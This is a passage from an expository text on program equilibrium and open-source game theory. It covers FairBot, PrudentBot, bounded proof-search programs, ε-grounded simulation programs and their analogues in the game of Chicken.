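This argument does not use Löb's theorem, but the proof that the two definitions of fairness are equivalent does. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* extends Payor's approach to groups of agents and estimates that its proofs are about a third as long as those that rely on Löb's theorem.

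### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. FairBot cooperates only when it finds a proof that its partner cooperates, so if PA is sound, the partner does cooperate. FairBot is therefore unexploitable, and with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 it always gets at least 1. If its proof system had a false axiom, FairBot might "prove" that a defector cooperates and get 0. FairBot cannot prove that PA is sound, so whoever submits the program has to trust PA.

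Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium, because a player who switches to another program gets at most 2 if the remaining FairBot cooperates and at most 1 if it defects. Unlike Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs, FairBots do not need matching texts, so two programmers who write theirs differently still get 2 each. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, stress that this kind of cooperation needs no prior coordination. The programs can even use different proof systems, provided both can prove everything in some shared system strong enough for the argument.

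### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, as Gauthier's constrained maximizer does, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which resembles Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. It cooperates only if it passes two checks:

- PA proves that the partner cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the partner defects against an unconditional defector.

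PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. An unconditional cooperator fails the second check because it cooperates with defectors too, so PrudentBot defects against it.

PrudentBot's match with FairBot shows why the second check needs the stronger system. PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector, which FairBot does because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates. PA proves that the defector defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. Proving that FairBot finds no such proof therefore requires the assumption that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove but PA+1 has as an axiom.

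PrudentBot also defects against a defector because its proof search finds nothing, so the same problem arises when it meets a copy of itself. If both checks used PA, two PrudentBots would defect against each other. When the second check uses PA+1, it succeeds, and PA can verify that it does. PrudentBot's choice then depends only on the first check, so the argument for two FairBots applies.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | FairBot | PrudentBot |
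|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Unconditional defector | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

These are the payoffs in Danielson's table, with FairBot as the conditional cooperator and PrudentBot as the reciprocal one. Danielson had to approximate his reciprocal rule to get it to cooperate with itself, whereas PrudentBot's definition implies that it cooperates with itself.

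PrudentBot has to check how its partner treats a third party. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program of this kind checks only how its partner treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with unconditional cooperators. Both FairBot and an unconditional cooperator provably cooperate with such a program, so a test that looks only for a proof of this cooperation cannot distinguish them.

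Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting unconditional cooperators with an example about a common cold. A patient can stay at home or go out and spread the virus. The virus is very unlikely to mutate and put her in hospital, though it could. Formally this is a Prisoner's Dilemma with an unconditional cooperator, yet nobody thinks she should infect her friends to repay the virus. The example works because the virus's welfare does not matter to her, so it does not answer Philipps's objection to treating trusting people this way. Barasz and colleagues note that if she cared about viruses as much as about her friends, her payoffs would no longer be those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

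### Programs with a limited search

FairBot's rule assumes that it can find out whether a proof exists. A real program with no limit on its search would never finish when there was no proof to find, so it would never get round to defecting. Critch and colleagues study programs that consider only proofs of at most k characters:

- DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates if it proves within k characters that its partner cooperates with it. Otherwise it defects.
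- CUPOD(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it proves within k characters that its partner defects against it. Otherwise it cooperates.

DUPOC is a FairBot with a limited search. Like FairBot, it can't be exploited, because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that its partner cooperates. CUPOD never exploits a partner, because it defects only if it finds a proof that its partner defects, but it can be exploited. If its proofs are limited to k = 10 characters, it cooperates even with an unconditional defector, because no proof is that short. With k = 1,000,000,000, it finds a proof and defects.

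To work out what two DUPOCs do, we need a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch (2016) proved. In simplified form, the theorem concerns a statement p[k] about a number k. Suppose the proof system proves that, for every k above some value, if p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, then p[k] is true. Then p[k] has such a proof whenever k is large enough.

The proof fits within the limit because one general argument covers every large k. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the characters needed to write k down, and their number grows only with the logarithm of k. As k increases, the limit soon exceeds the proof's length.

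Let p[k] be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy". If this has a proof of at most k characters, DUPOC(k) finds it and cooperates, so the condition of the theorem holds. For large k, two DUPOCs therefore cooperate and get 2 each. But the same reasoning applies to "CUPOD(k) defects against its copy". A short enough proof of that statement would make CUPOD(k) defect, so for large k such a proof exists, and two CUPODs defect and get 1 each.

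Two CUPODs do worse together than two DUPOCs, although CUPOD seems the friendlier program. Two CUPODs also do worse with more computing power, since they cooperate by default when their limits are too small for any proof. Critch and colleagues described two DUPOCs to a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who had around five minutes to discuss the case. About 95% predicted that the search would run out and the programs would defect.

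The result also holds for programs that cooperate with a probability below 1. Suppose a program cooperates with probability q once it proves that its partner cooperates with probability at least q. If q is 0.9, two such programs both cooperate at least 80% of the time, or 81% if they randomise independently.

Critch and colleagues also considered programs that prove conditional statements. One, CIMCIC, cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my partner cooperates". For large k, CIMCICs cooperate with each other and with DUPOC, although two CIMCICs might seem stuck because each one's cooperation is conditional on the other's. Another program, DIMCID, defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my partner defects", which looks like a sensible precaution against exploitation.

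### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems in their 2022 paper. Some concern better tools, such as a simpler proof of Löb's theorem, a general account of proof lengths, or a DUPOC that runs on an ordinary computer. Others concern what happens when particular programs meet. The simplest of these was DUPOC against CUPOD. They conjectured that DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate, giving DUPOC a payoff of 3 and CUPOD 0.

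The symmetry between the two programs suggests this but does not prove it. If mirror-image programs had to do opposite things, DUPOC would be the one that defects, because it is unexploitable. But exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker, so symmetry does not guarantee opposite actions. If proofs about cooperation were slightly shorter than the matching proofs about defection, for example, one search might succeed where the other failed.

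Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, made the argument work by specifying a proof system with the required symmetry. They added to PA two symbols, one for each act, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, and every symbol counts equally. Their argument has four steps:

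1. Take any proof and exchange the two act symbols throughout. The result is a valid proof of the exchanged statement, and it has the same length.
2. DUPOC searches for a proof of "CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC". Exchanging the acts turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC, so the statement becomes "DUPOC defects against CUPOD", which is what CUPOD searches for. With the same limit k, the two searches therefore succeed together or fail together.
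3. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. DUPOC is unexploitable, so this cannot happen.
4. Both searches therefore fail. DUPOC defects by default, and CUPOD cooperates by default.

The exchange requires care because statements refer to programs by code numbers, which must also change correctly. Duclaux and colleagues constructed program names that change correctly.

The result holds for every k. CUPOD's partner defects, but the proof of this is always too long for CUPOD to find. This settles the conjecture for this proof system. In a system without the symmetry, soundness still rules out DUPOC cooperating while CUPOD defects, but it does not determine which of the other three outcomes occurs.

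### The machine-checked version

Arguments about programs that prove things about each other are easy to get wrong. Duclaux and colleagues formalised theirs in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. They designed the definitions and theorems, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months. Another Lean project had already formalised programs like FairBot with unlimited searches, but theirs was the first to cover limited searches.

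More than half of the code proves a single fact used in the bounded version of Löb's theorem. In step 1 of the argument about Ψ, the proof system has to verify one of its own proofs, and the length of this verification matters because the search is limited. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this length is at most proportional to the length of the proof being verified. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough. The proof that two DUPOCs cooperate with each other no longer needs the assumption, at least in their system.

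They also found a mistake in the 2022 paper, which states that DIMCID cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. In logic, "if I cooperate, my partner defects" is automatically true when "I cooperate" is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove this conditional, which would make DIMCID defect. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists for large k, so the rule meant as a precaution makes DIMCID defect against every partner.

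The kernel guarantees that the theorems follow from the definitions, but people still have to judge whether the definitions describe the intended programs. Duclaux and colleagues reduced the number of definitions to judge to ten, built on an existing Lean library for mathematical logic.

### Proving that a search fails

Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs in their main table. The other nine depend on how long a proof must be to show that another program's search fails.

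For example, one program cooperates with every partner except CUPOD, which it recognises by its exact text. When it meets DUPOC, it searches for a proof that DUPOC's text is CUPOD's, finds none, and cooperates. To cooperate in return, DUPOC has to prove within k symbols that this search through all proofs of up to k symbols finds nothing. If a proof that short exists, both programs cooperate. If not, DUPOC defects and exploits its cooperating partner.

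A proof that a search fails can exceed the limit of that search. An example is a program that searches for a proof that it defects against its copy, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and so it would have proved a false statement. Soundness rules this out, so the search fails and the program defects. A proof that the search fails and the program therefore defects must exceed the limit, because otherwise the search would have found it.

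The nine undecided pairings are related to a question about the length of consistency proofs. For any number n, the system can prove that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, because there are only finitely many to check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that proving this takes at least n^ε symbols, for some ε above zero. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result showing whether about n symbols are enough. They prove that about n symbols would be enough if DUPOC could find the proof it needs in the example.

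PrudentBot avoided this difficulty by using PA+1. A program with a limited search can only be given a higher limit. Duclaux and colleagues built a PrudentBot that uses the same limit for both checks, but whether it cooperates with a copy of itself depends on the undecided proof lengths.

| Open problem from 2022 | Answer in the system of Duclaux and colleagues |
|---|---|
| DUPOC against CUPOD | DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, for every k |
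| DUPOC against DIMCID | Both defect, for large k |
| CUPOD against CIMCIC | Undecided: both cooperate, both defect, or only CUPOD cooperates |
| PrudentBot with a limited search | It exists, but whether it cooperates with its copy is undecided |

### Is the search practical?

The programs that Critch and colleagues wrote go through every possible text in alphabetical order and check whether each one is a proof. With 100 available characters, there are 10^100 texts of just 50 characters, so no computer could complete even a short search. Duclaux and colleagues filled in their table by proving what the programs would do rather than running the searches.

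Critch and colleagues reply that their theorems do not depend on the order of the search. If two DUPOCs try the proof of their own mutual cooperation first, they find it in a fraction of a second. More generally, a program could use the methods that proof assistants use to find promising proofs early. This works well for expected partners but helps less when there is no proof to find, because DUPOC has to exhaust its search before it defects. A designer could let the program stop as soon as it proves that its partner defects, since soundness then guarantees that the original search would fail. The program would still have to run the whole search against partners about which it can prove nothing.

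Nobody has calculated how large k must be for two DUPOCs to cooperate. The existing proofs show that a threshold exists but give no usable number, so it is unknown how much computation cooperation would take. Levine lists finding the threshold as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

### How much do the details matter?

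Programs that cooperate based on proofs can do so even when their code is worded differently, unlike programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Critch showed that this also extends to programs with different designs. Roughly, DUPOC cooperates with any program that always cooperates with partners whose cooperation is easy to verify. Clear code is an advantage, because DUPOC defects against a program whose code is too tangled to analyse within its limit, even if that program would have cooperated.

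However, small differences in logic can matter a lot. DUPOC and CUPOD are both designed to match their partner's act and differ only in what they do when they find no proof, yet two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect. PrudentBot fails to cooperate with itself if its second check uses the wrong proof system. Experts missed DIMCID's flaw for four years. Because a plausible condition can fail in these ways, a programmer who wants a program to cooperate conditionally has to prove what the program will do against its likely partners.

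The outcome also depends on which program the partner must provably cooperate with. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with anyone who provably cooperates with FairBot. JustBot acts just like FairBot towards any partner that responds only to behaviour. But a partner that recognises FairBot's exact text and cooperates only with that program would exploit JustBot, though not FairBot.

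Programs that single out a particular partner may be rare in practice, but they can affect which programs spread. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common, using payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. With eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD and the two unconditional ones, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one. They then added one program that cooperates with everyone except DUPOC and another that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. The share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%. The program that targets DUPOC cooperates with unconditional defectors, which gives them an advantage over DUPOC.

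## Cooperating after simulating the other program

A program can find out what its partner will do by running the partner's code, without having to prove anything. It runs that code with its own source code as input, then makes the same choice the partner's program made. This works when only one player simulates the other, because the other player then does best by cooperating.

Simulating the other program fails when both players do it. Row's program starts by running Column's, which starts by running Row's, and so on. No run finishes, so neither program outputs an act. A simulation has to finish before it yields any information, but FairBot avoids a similar regress because a short proof can establish what both programs do.

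### Stopping the regress

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a fix that takes one extra line of code. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its partner. Otherwise, it runs the partner's program and copies the result. Programmers call this the ε-grounded Fair Bot, shortened here to "the ε-grounded program".

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.01. Row's program cooperates at once one time in a hundred and otherwise runs Column's program, which follows the same rule and may run Row's again. The chance that the chain continues beyond n runs is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 runs and 0.7% for 500. Because this chance falls towards zero, the chain ends with probability one. The last run cooperates, the run that called it copies that act, and so on back to the start, so Row's program cooperates. Column's program runs its own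 chain and cooperates too.

Each run has a probability ε of being the last. The expected number of runs, counting the first, is therefore 1/ε, or 100 in this case.

Cooperating is also the best reply to this program. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates gives up 1 and adds 2 to the partner's payoff. If Column's program cooperates with probability x when it meets Row's, Row's cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, and Column expects

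1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)x] − x = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)x.

If Column always defects, x is 0 and he gets 1 + 2ε. If he always cooperates, he gets 2. When ε is below 1/2, his payoff rises with x, so he does best to always cooperate. This limit on ε depends on the payoffs, and is 2/3 for the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 that Oesterheld (2022) uses in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.

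### What the program secures and what it gives away

Unlike the exact-copy program, the ε-grounded program responds only to what its partner does, so two programmers can write it differently, choose different values of ε and still get 2 each. It also works with a partner whose code nobody can interpret, as long as the code runs. Researchers call such programs robust, but Oesterheld told Filan (2026) in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP that the term still has no formal definition. It is unclear, for example, how severely a program should treat a partner that cooperates 95% of the time.

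Unlike the exact-copy program and FairBot, the ε-grounded program can be exploited slightly. Against a partner who always defects, it cooperates with probability ε, so it gets 1 − ε on average and the defector gets 1 + 2ε. With ε = 0.01, the payoffs are 0.99 and 1.02. A smaller ε reduces the defector's gain, but two ε-grounded programs then take longer to cooperate. At ε = 0.001, a defector gets only 1.002, but the expected number of runs rises to 1,000.

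Like FairBot, the ε-grounded program cooperates with unconditional cooperators. Oesterheld doubts that this is always a mistake. Suppose Column picks his program at random from a list. The first program cooperates unconditionally, the second cooperates only with partners that cooperate with the first, the third only with partners that cooperate with the second, and so on. He picks the first with probability 10%, the second with probability 9%, and so on, with each probability 0.9 times the one before. If Row's program defects against the first and cooperates with the rest, her payoff rises by 1 in the 10% of cases where she meets the first. But in another 9% of cases she meets the second, which defects against her, and she gets 0 instead of 2. On average she loses 0.08.

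Filan replied that real tournaments contain many badly written programs, and that a good entrant should exploit them. Oesterheld agreed about tournaments, where he guessed that perhaps 30% of the entries do nothing useful. It is less clear how to recognise a program that can be exploited. Row wants to know whether her partner would still cooperate if she defected. But her program can only run the partner against particular programs, and an unconditional defector is a different program from her own, so testing the partner against one may not answer her question. She could add a check for partners that never look at their input, but Oesterheld considers such checks a trick rather than a principled solution.

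### More than one simulation

Oesterheld compares the ε-grounded program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Cooperating outright corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to looking back one round. He showed how to convert other strategies in the same way, but only those that depend only on the partner's last move. A strategy that keeps defecting once the partner has defected depends on every earlier round, which takes more simulations.

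Running more than one simulation can bring the regress back. Suppose three players submit programs that each simulate both of the others with probability 1 − ε and otherwise cooperate at once. Each run starts 2(1 − ε) further runs on average. If ε is below 1/2, this is more than one, so the simulations may never end. A program halts if it cooperates at once or if both of its simulations halt, so its probability of halting, h, satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h². For ε below 1/2, the relevant solution is h = ε/(1 − ε), which is only 1/9 when ε is 0.1.

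Cooper and colleagues show that simulating one of the other players, chosen at random, is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. In their three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can punish a defector by defecting, without knowing who defected first.

In another of their games, the players do need to know why someone defected. Each of two partners either cooperates, which gives all three players 3, or defects, which gives him 8 and the others nothing. The third player, the judge, can take 3 from one partner and give it to the other. A partner gains 5 by defecting, but he loses 3 if the other partner defects in return and another 3 if the judge fines him, so it takes both penalties to deter him. If the judge simulates one partner and sees him defect, she cannot tell whether he started it or was punishing the other, and if she fines the wrong partner, the 3 goes to the one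 who started it.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. All the programs get the same random sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, and each proceeds as follows:

1. It counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Call this count T. If ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, then T is 2.
2. If T is 0, it acts without simulating anyone.
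3. Otherwise it runs every player's program, including its own, on shortened copies of the sequence. With the first number removed, the count is 1. With the first two removed, it is 0.
4. It treats the results as the history of a repeated game and chooses its act accordingly.

Every simulation has a smaller count than the program that started it, so the process must stop. The judge can now look back through the rounds and see who defected first. This corresponds to a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round, in which only the last round is real. If ε is small enough, the folk theorem therefore holds for these programs too, including for joint lotteries, as long as each player gets more than the theorem's minimum. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) proves a similar result for players who share a device that simulates the whole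 game between them.

The programs repeat much of their work unless they store their results. With three players and T = 10, a program and its nested simulations make 4¹⁰ (more than a million) runs, of which only 31 are different. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected running time is infinite for small ε if the programs store nothing. If they store results, the time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, provided that choosing an act from the history is quick.

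The players now also need a common source of random numbers and the same way of counting rounds. If they choose different values of ε, the programs still halt, but the correspondence with a repeated game no longer holds.

### Without shared random numbers

If each program has only its own random numbers, two programs may simulate different histories. If everybody cooperates in one simulated history but someone defects in the other, the two programs cannot coordinate a punishment.

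Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates who divide 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who cheats alone takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, they can enforce a split of 9 each, but one lawyer alone has no effect on a cheat.

Suppose the first pirate's program cheats three quarters of the time. He can write it so that, within any one simulated history, it cheats in every round or in none. Each of the others therefore detects the cheating with probability about 3/4. If they hire lawyers whenever they detect it, both hire them only 9/16 of the time, and not necessarily when he actually cheats. He averages 10.75, more than the 10 he gets by cooperating. If they punish him by cheating instead, he still averages 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, no programs that learn about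 each other only by simulation can keep all three pirates cooperating.

Separate random numbers can cause trouble for two players as well. In one example, similar to the case of Hume's farmers, the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second. The money doubles if sent, and the second player can keep all $6 or return $4. If the first player simulates the second once and sends the money only if the simulated partner returns $4, the second player earns the most by keeping all $6 a quarter of the time. He then averages $2.25, compared with $2 for always returning $4.

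The first player can fix this by simulating the second player twice, with independent random numbers, and sending the money only if he returns it both times. If the second player is greedy with probability q, he now gets 2 − 6q² + 4q³ on average, which for any q above zero is less than the 2 he gets by always returning the money. Both programs halt because the second player's program returns the money without simulating anyone. When two programs simulate each other, extra simulations may keep them from halting.

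The folk theorem still holds without shared random numbers in games where each player's act adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do, because correlation between acts then doesn't change average payoffs. The judge's game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 are both of this kind. In the judge's game, a partner who defects with probability q gains 5q and loses 6q(1 − ε) through the two penalties, so he is better off cooperating if ε is below 1/6. For other games, nobody yet knows exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain.

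### Predictions of limited depth

The ε-grounded program sometimes cooperates without simulating its partner, so that its simulations eventually stop. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, an informal proposal, tries to avoid this blind cooperation by giving each player an accurate prediction. The prediction is a string of letters, C for cooperate and D for defect. The first letter gives the partner's act, the second gives what the partner predicted the player would do, the third gives what the partner predicted the player would predict, and so on. A strategy has limited depth if it reads only a fixed number of letters.

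Each strategy must also specify what to do with an empty prediction. This settles cases where several predictions would be self-consistent, as when two players copy each other. One player, chosen at random, acts on an empty prediction. The other acts on a prediction of that action, the first acts on a prediction of that response, and so on indefinitely. Each player's probability of cooperating is how often it cooperates in the long run of this process.

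The counterpart of FairBot cooperates if the prediction is empty and otherwise copies the prediction's first letter. When two of them meet, they produce CCCC..., so both cooperate. Against a defector, cooperating blindly at the start does not affect the long-run frequency, so the strategy loses nothing.

A counterpart of PrudentBot uses the opening moves to test its partner without penalty. It defects on very short predictions and then cooperates for a while. With a copy of itself, the moves are DD, CC, CC and so on (its own move first in each pair), and the two settle into mutual cooperation. With an unconditional cooperator, the moves are DC, CC, DC, DC and so on, and it eventually defects at every turn while its partner cooperates.

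A commenter on the proposal objected that real agents have to produce their own predictions and would need protection from a partner that behaves fairly whenever the string is finite but defects when it is infinite. The commenter thought the agents would therefore have to prove that the partner followed the rules of the scheme, using the kind of argument that lets two FairBots cooperate. Agents that can prove this could use the same argument to cooperate directly. This is a good objection to the scheme as a practical method, but not to the result that follows if accurate predictions are available.

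### Do differently built programs cooperate?

A program that cooperates only with others of its own design would have little advantage over the exact-copy program. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld checked whether the ε-grounded program cooperates with the main proof-based programs.

The ε-grounded program and FairBot cooperate with each other. The ε-grounded program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it cooperates if FairBot does. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates, FairBot finds it and both programs cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. CIMCIC, which looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my partner cooperates", does not need Löb's theorem, because this statement follows directly from the ε-grounded program's code.

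PrudentBot requires proof that its partner defects against an unconditional defector. The ε-grounded program fails this test because it cooperates with an unconditional defector with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxed the test to require proof that the partner defects with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is no more than 1 − ε. The table gives the payoffs for ε = 0.01.

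| Partner | ε-grounded program gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Another ε-grounded program | 2 | 2 |
| FairBot or CIMCIC | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot with θ = 0.95 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot as first defined | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Exact-copy program | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Unconditional defector | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 2 |

FairBot, CIMCIC, the relaxed PrudentBot and the ε-grounded program all cooperate with one another, and any pair of them is a program equilibrium. Two players can therefore choose different methods without talking first, but their settings must be compatible. For example, at ε = 0.1 the ε-grounded program would fail PrudentBot's 95% test.

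### Simulation or proof

Duclaux and colleagues point out that a successful simulation is a proof of what the simulated program does, though simulating a program and searching for a proof about it still differ in practice.

Simulation avoids a search through possible proofs, but it takes at least as long as running the partner's program. An ε-grounded program that simulates FairBot has to wait for FairBot's whole proof search. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* notes that long running times are a problem for the ε-grounded program too. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a program could recognise common partners and skip the repeated simulation. Two ε-grounded programs always eventually copy a cooperative act, so a program that recognised this pairing could cooperate at once. This amounts to adding a small, specialised proof search.

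The methods also treat randomised partners differently. Suppose a partner cooperates 60% of the time, regardless of its opponent. The ε-grounded program samples one act and copies it, so with ε = 0.01 it cooperates 60.4% of the time, and the partner's average payoff is about 1.61. FairBot finds no proof that the partner will cooperate, so it always defects, and the partner averages 0.4. Programs that look for proof that the partner cooperates with some minimum probability are less strict, but simulation roughly matches the partner's rate of cooperation without any threshold. In a single game, the sampled act may still differ from the partner's actual one.

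The greatest danger for a simulator is a partner that can detect when it is being simulated. Such a partner could cooperate in every simulation, then defect in the real game and get a payoff of 3. In the program game, the partner cannot distinguish the two because it receives the same kind of input in both. A real computer may provide other clues, such as the number of nested runs in progress.

The source of random numbers can also help a program tell whether it is in a simulation. Players without a common source could combine their own random numbers, as in the lottery of Kalai and colleagues, and Cooper and colleagues suggest generating the shared sequence from the result. But such a sequence has only finitely many possible starting points, so T has a largest possible value. A program that found itself at that value would know that it was not in a simulation and could defect without being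 detected. Cooper and colleagues expect the gain from defecting in this case to shrink towards zero as the random numbers get longer.

This trick does not work against a program that proves what its partner will do in the real game, because the code it analyses includes the condition that separates real play from simulation. But the program must be able to analyse that code, and Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, even though the network is easy to run.

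## Chicken: when being readable invites threats

FairBot and the exact-copy program always defect against a partner who always defects, and the ε-grounded program nearly always does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they lose nothing by this, because nobody can get more than 1 from such a partner. In Chicken, defecting means going straight, and a driver whose partner is bound to go straight gets 1 by swerving and 0 by crashing. An unexploitable rule never swerves for a partner who goes straight, so it crashes into such partners and gets the worst payoff in the game.

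### Reading a commitment to go straight

Suppose Row can read what Column will do before she acts, and she chooses her best reply. Column knows this, so he commits to going straight. Row reads his commitment and swerves, so she gets 1 and he gets 3. If neither could read the other, they might play the mixed equilibrium, in which each swerves half the time and expects 1.5. Compared with that equilibrium, Row's ability to read Column lowers her payoff by 0.5 and doubles his.

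Inspection harms Row only because Column knows about it. If she could inspect him secretly, he would still swerve half the time. She would get 3 when he swerved and 1 when he didn't, for an average of 2. But if he knows that she can inspect him, she would do better to give up that ability where he can see her do it.

In Howard's metagames, Row's best rule depends heavily on the underlying game. In RC[PD], where Row picks an act for each of Column's four possible responses, her best rule gave Column a reason to imitate her. Here is her best rule for Chicken.

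| Column's response | Row's best act | Payoffs (Row, Column) |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | Go straight | 3, 1 |
| Always go straight | Swerve | 1, 3 |
| Imitate Row | Swerve | 2, 2 |
| Do the opposite of Row | Go straight | 3, 1 |

No other rule does better for Row, whatever Column chooses. But Column can work this out, so he does best by always going straight. In Chicken, the reasoning that led both players to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves Row with a payoff of 1 and Column with 3.

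According to Philipps, the best way to get a partner to cooperate is a credible promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a credible threat in Chicken. He borrows an example about two Dutch farmers whose fields lie behind the same dike. Somebody has to reinforce it before a storm tide. Either farmer can do the job alone, but he loses a lot of working time, and if neither does it, both are flooded. If one farmer visibly leaves for the week, the other will probably reinforce the dike.

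### Five rules compared

Five rules cover most of what a driver might do:

- **Always swerve.**
- **Always go straight.**
- **Best reply** works out how its partner would respond to each act and picks the act that pays it most.
- **Mirror** does whatever its partner does.
- **Yield to yielders** swerves for a partner whose rule would swerve for someone bound to swerve. It goes straight against everyone else.

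The table shows the payoff to the rule named at the left. In the last column, the partner reads that rule, then picks whichever of the five rules gives the partner the highest payoff.

| | Always swerve | Always go straight | Best reply | Mirror | Yield to yielders | Partner reads it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Always go straight | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
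| Best reply | 3 | 1 | 1 or 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mirror | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 or 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Yield to yielders | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Two entries are open because the rules don't determine what happens. Two mirrors may both swerve or both go straight. When two best repliers meet, one should swerve and the other go straight, but nothing decides which.

Best reply never gets less than 1, and it gets 3 from a partner who always swerves, but it makes going straight profitable for others. Yield to yielders takes advantage of this. It goes straight against a best replier because a best replier would go straight against anyone bound to swerve. The best replier then gives way. Mirror and yield to yielders both get 2 from a partner who has read them, because going straight would only cause a crash. The same policy makes them crash whenever they meet someone who always goes straight.

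If all five rules are equally common, always going straight has the lowest average, 1.2, but it does best of the five when the partner reads it first.

Danielson included Chicken in his tournaments, and reports that his moral programs did better than amoral competitors in both Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Artificial Morality* discusses Chicken in a part on flexibility, information and acquiescence. To acquiesce, in the ordinary sense, is to let someone else have the better outcome without a fight. Cooperating with a defector in this way lowers a player's payoff from 1 to 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but raises it from 0 to 1 in Chicken. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, if nobody adapted it to Chicken, would get 3 from partners who always swerve, but would crash into partners who never do and get 0.

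### Bullies and second-degree bullies

Philipps sorts rules by level of reflection, much as Howard did. At the lowest level, a player swerves or goes straight. One level up, a player responds to the move it expects from its partner, which gives four types. The Soft always swerve and the Tough never do. The Righteous mirror the move they expect, and Philipps compares them to a driver who enters a junction on a green light although he can see another car coming. The Bully goes straight if it expects its partner to swerve, and otherwise swerves. Bullying would be irrational in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it succeeds in Chicken.

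Two bullies deadlock, as two best repliers do, because each waits to find out whether the other is soft or tough. One of them can break the deadlock by responding to the other's rule instead of the other's act. Philipps's "second degree bully" goes straight against the Soft and ordinary bullies, and swerves for the Tough and the Righteous. It gets a payoff of 3 against an ordinary bully. But if the ordinary bully also becomes a second degree bully, they are deadlocked again.

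The second-degree bully follows the same rule as Row in the table based on Howard's metagames. Philipps points out that it is also nearly the same as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. The two treat three of the four types alike and differ only in that the second-degree bully swerves for the Tough.

Reflection does not help a bully against Tough players, who don't read their opponents' decision functions and get a payoff of 3 from bullies of either degree. A player who expects to meet partners that can read its decision function may therefore do best by being visibly unable to read theirs.

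Philipps would break these deadlocks with the same default as for reciprocal cooperators, so two ordinary bullies would both swerve and get 2 each. But either of them could get 3 by becoming a second-degree bully, because the default applies only to players with the same rule. Philipps thinks fewer rules are both moral and rational in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that legislators may therefore have more reason to intervene.

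### The race to commit

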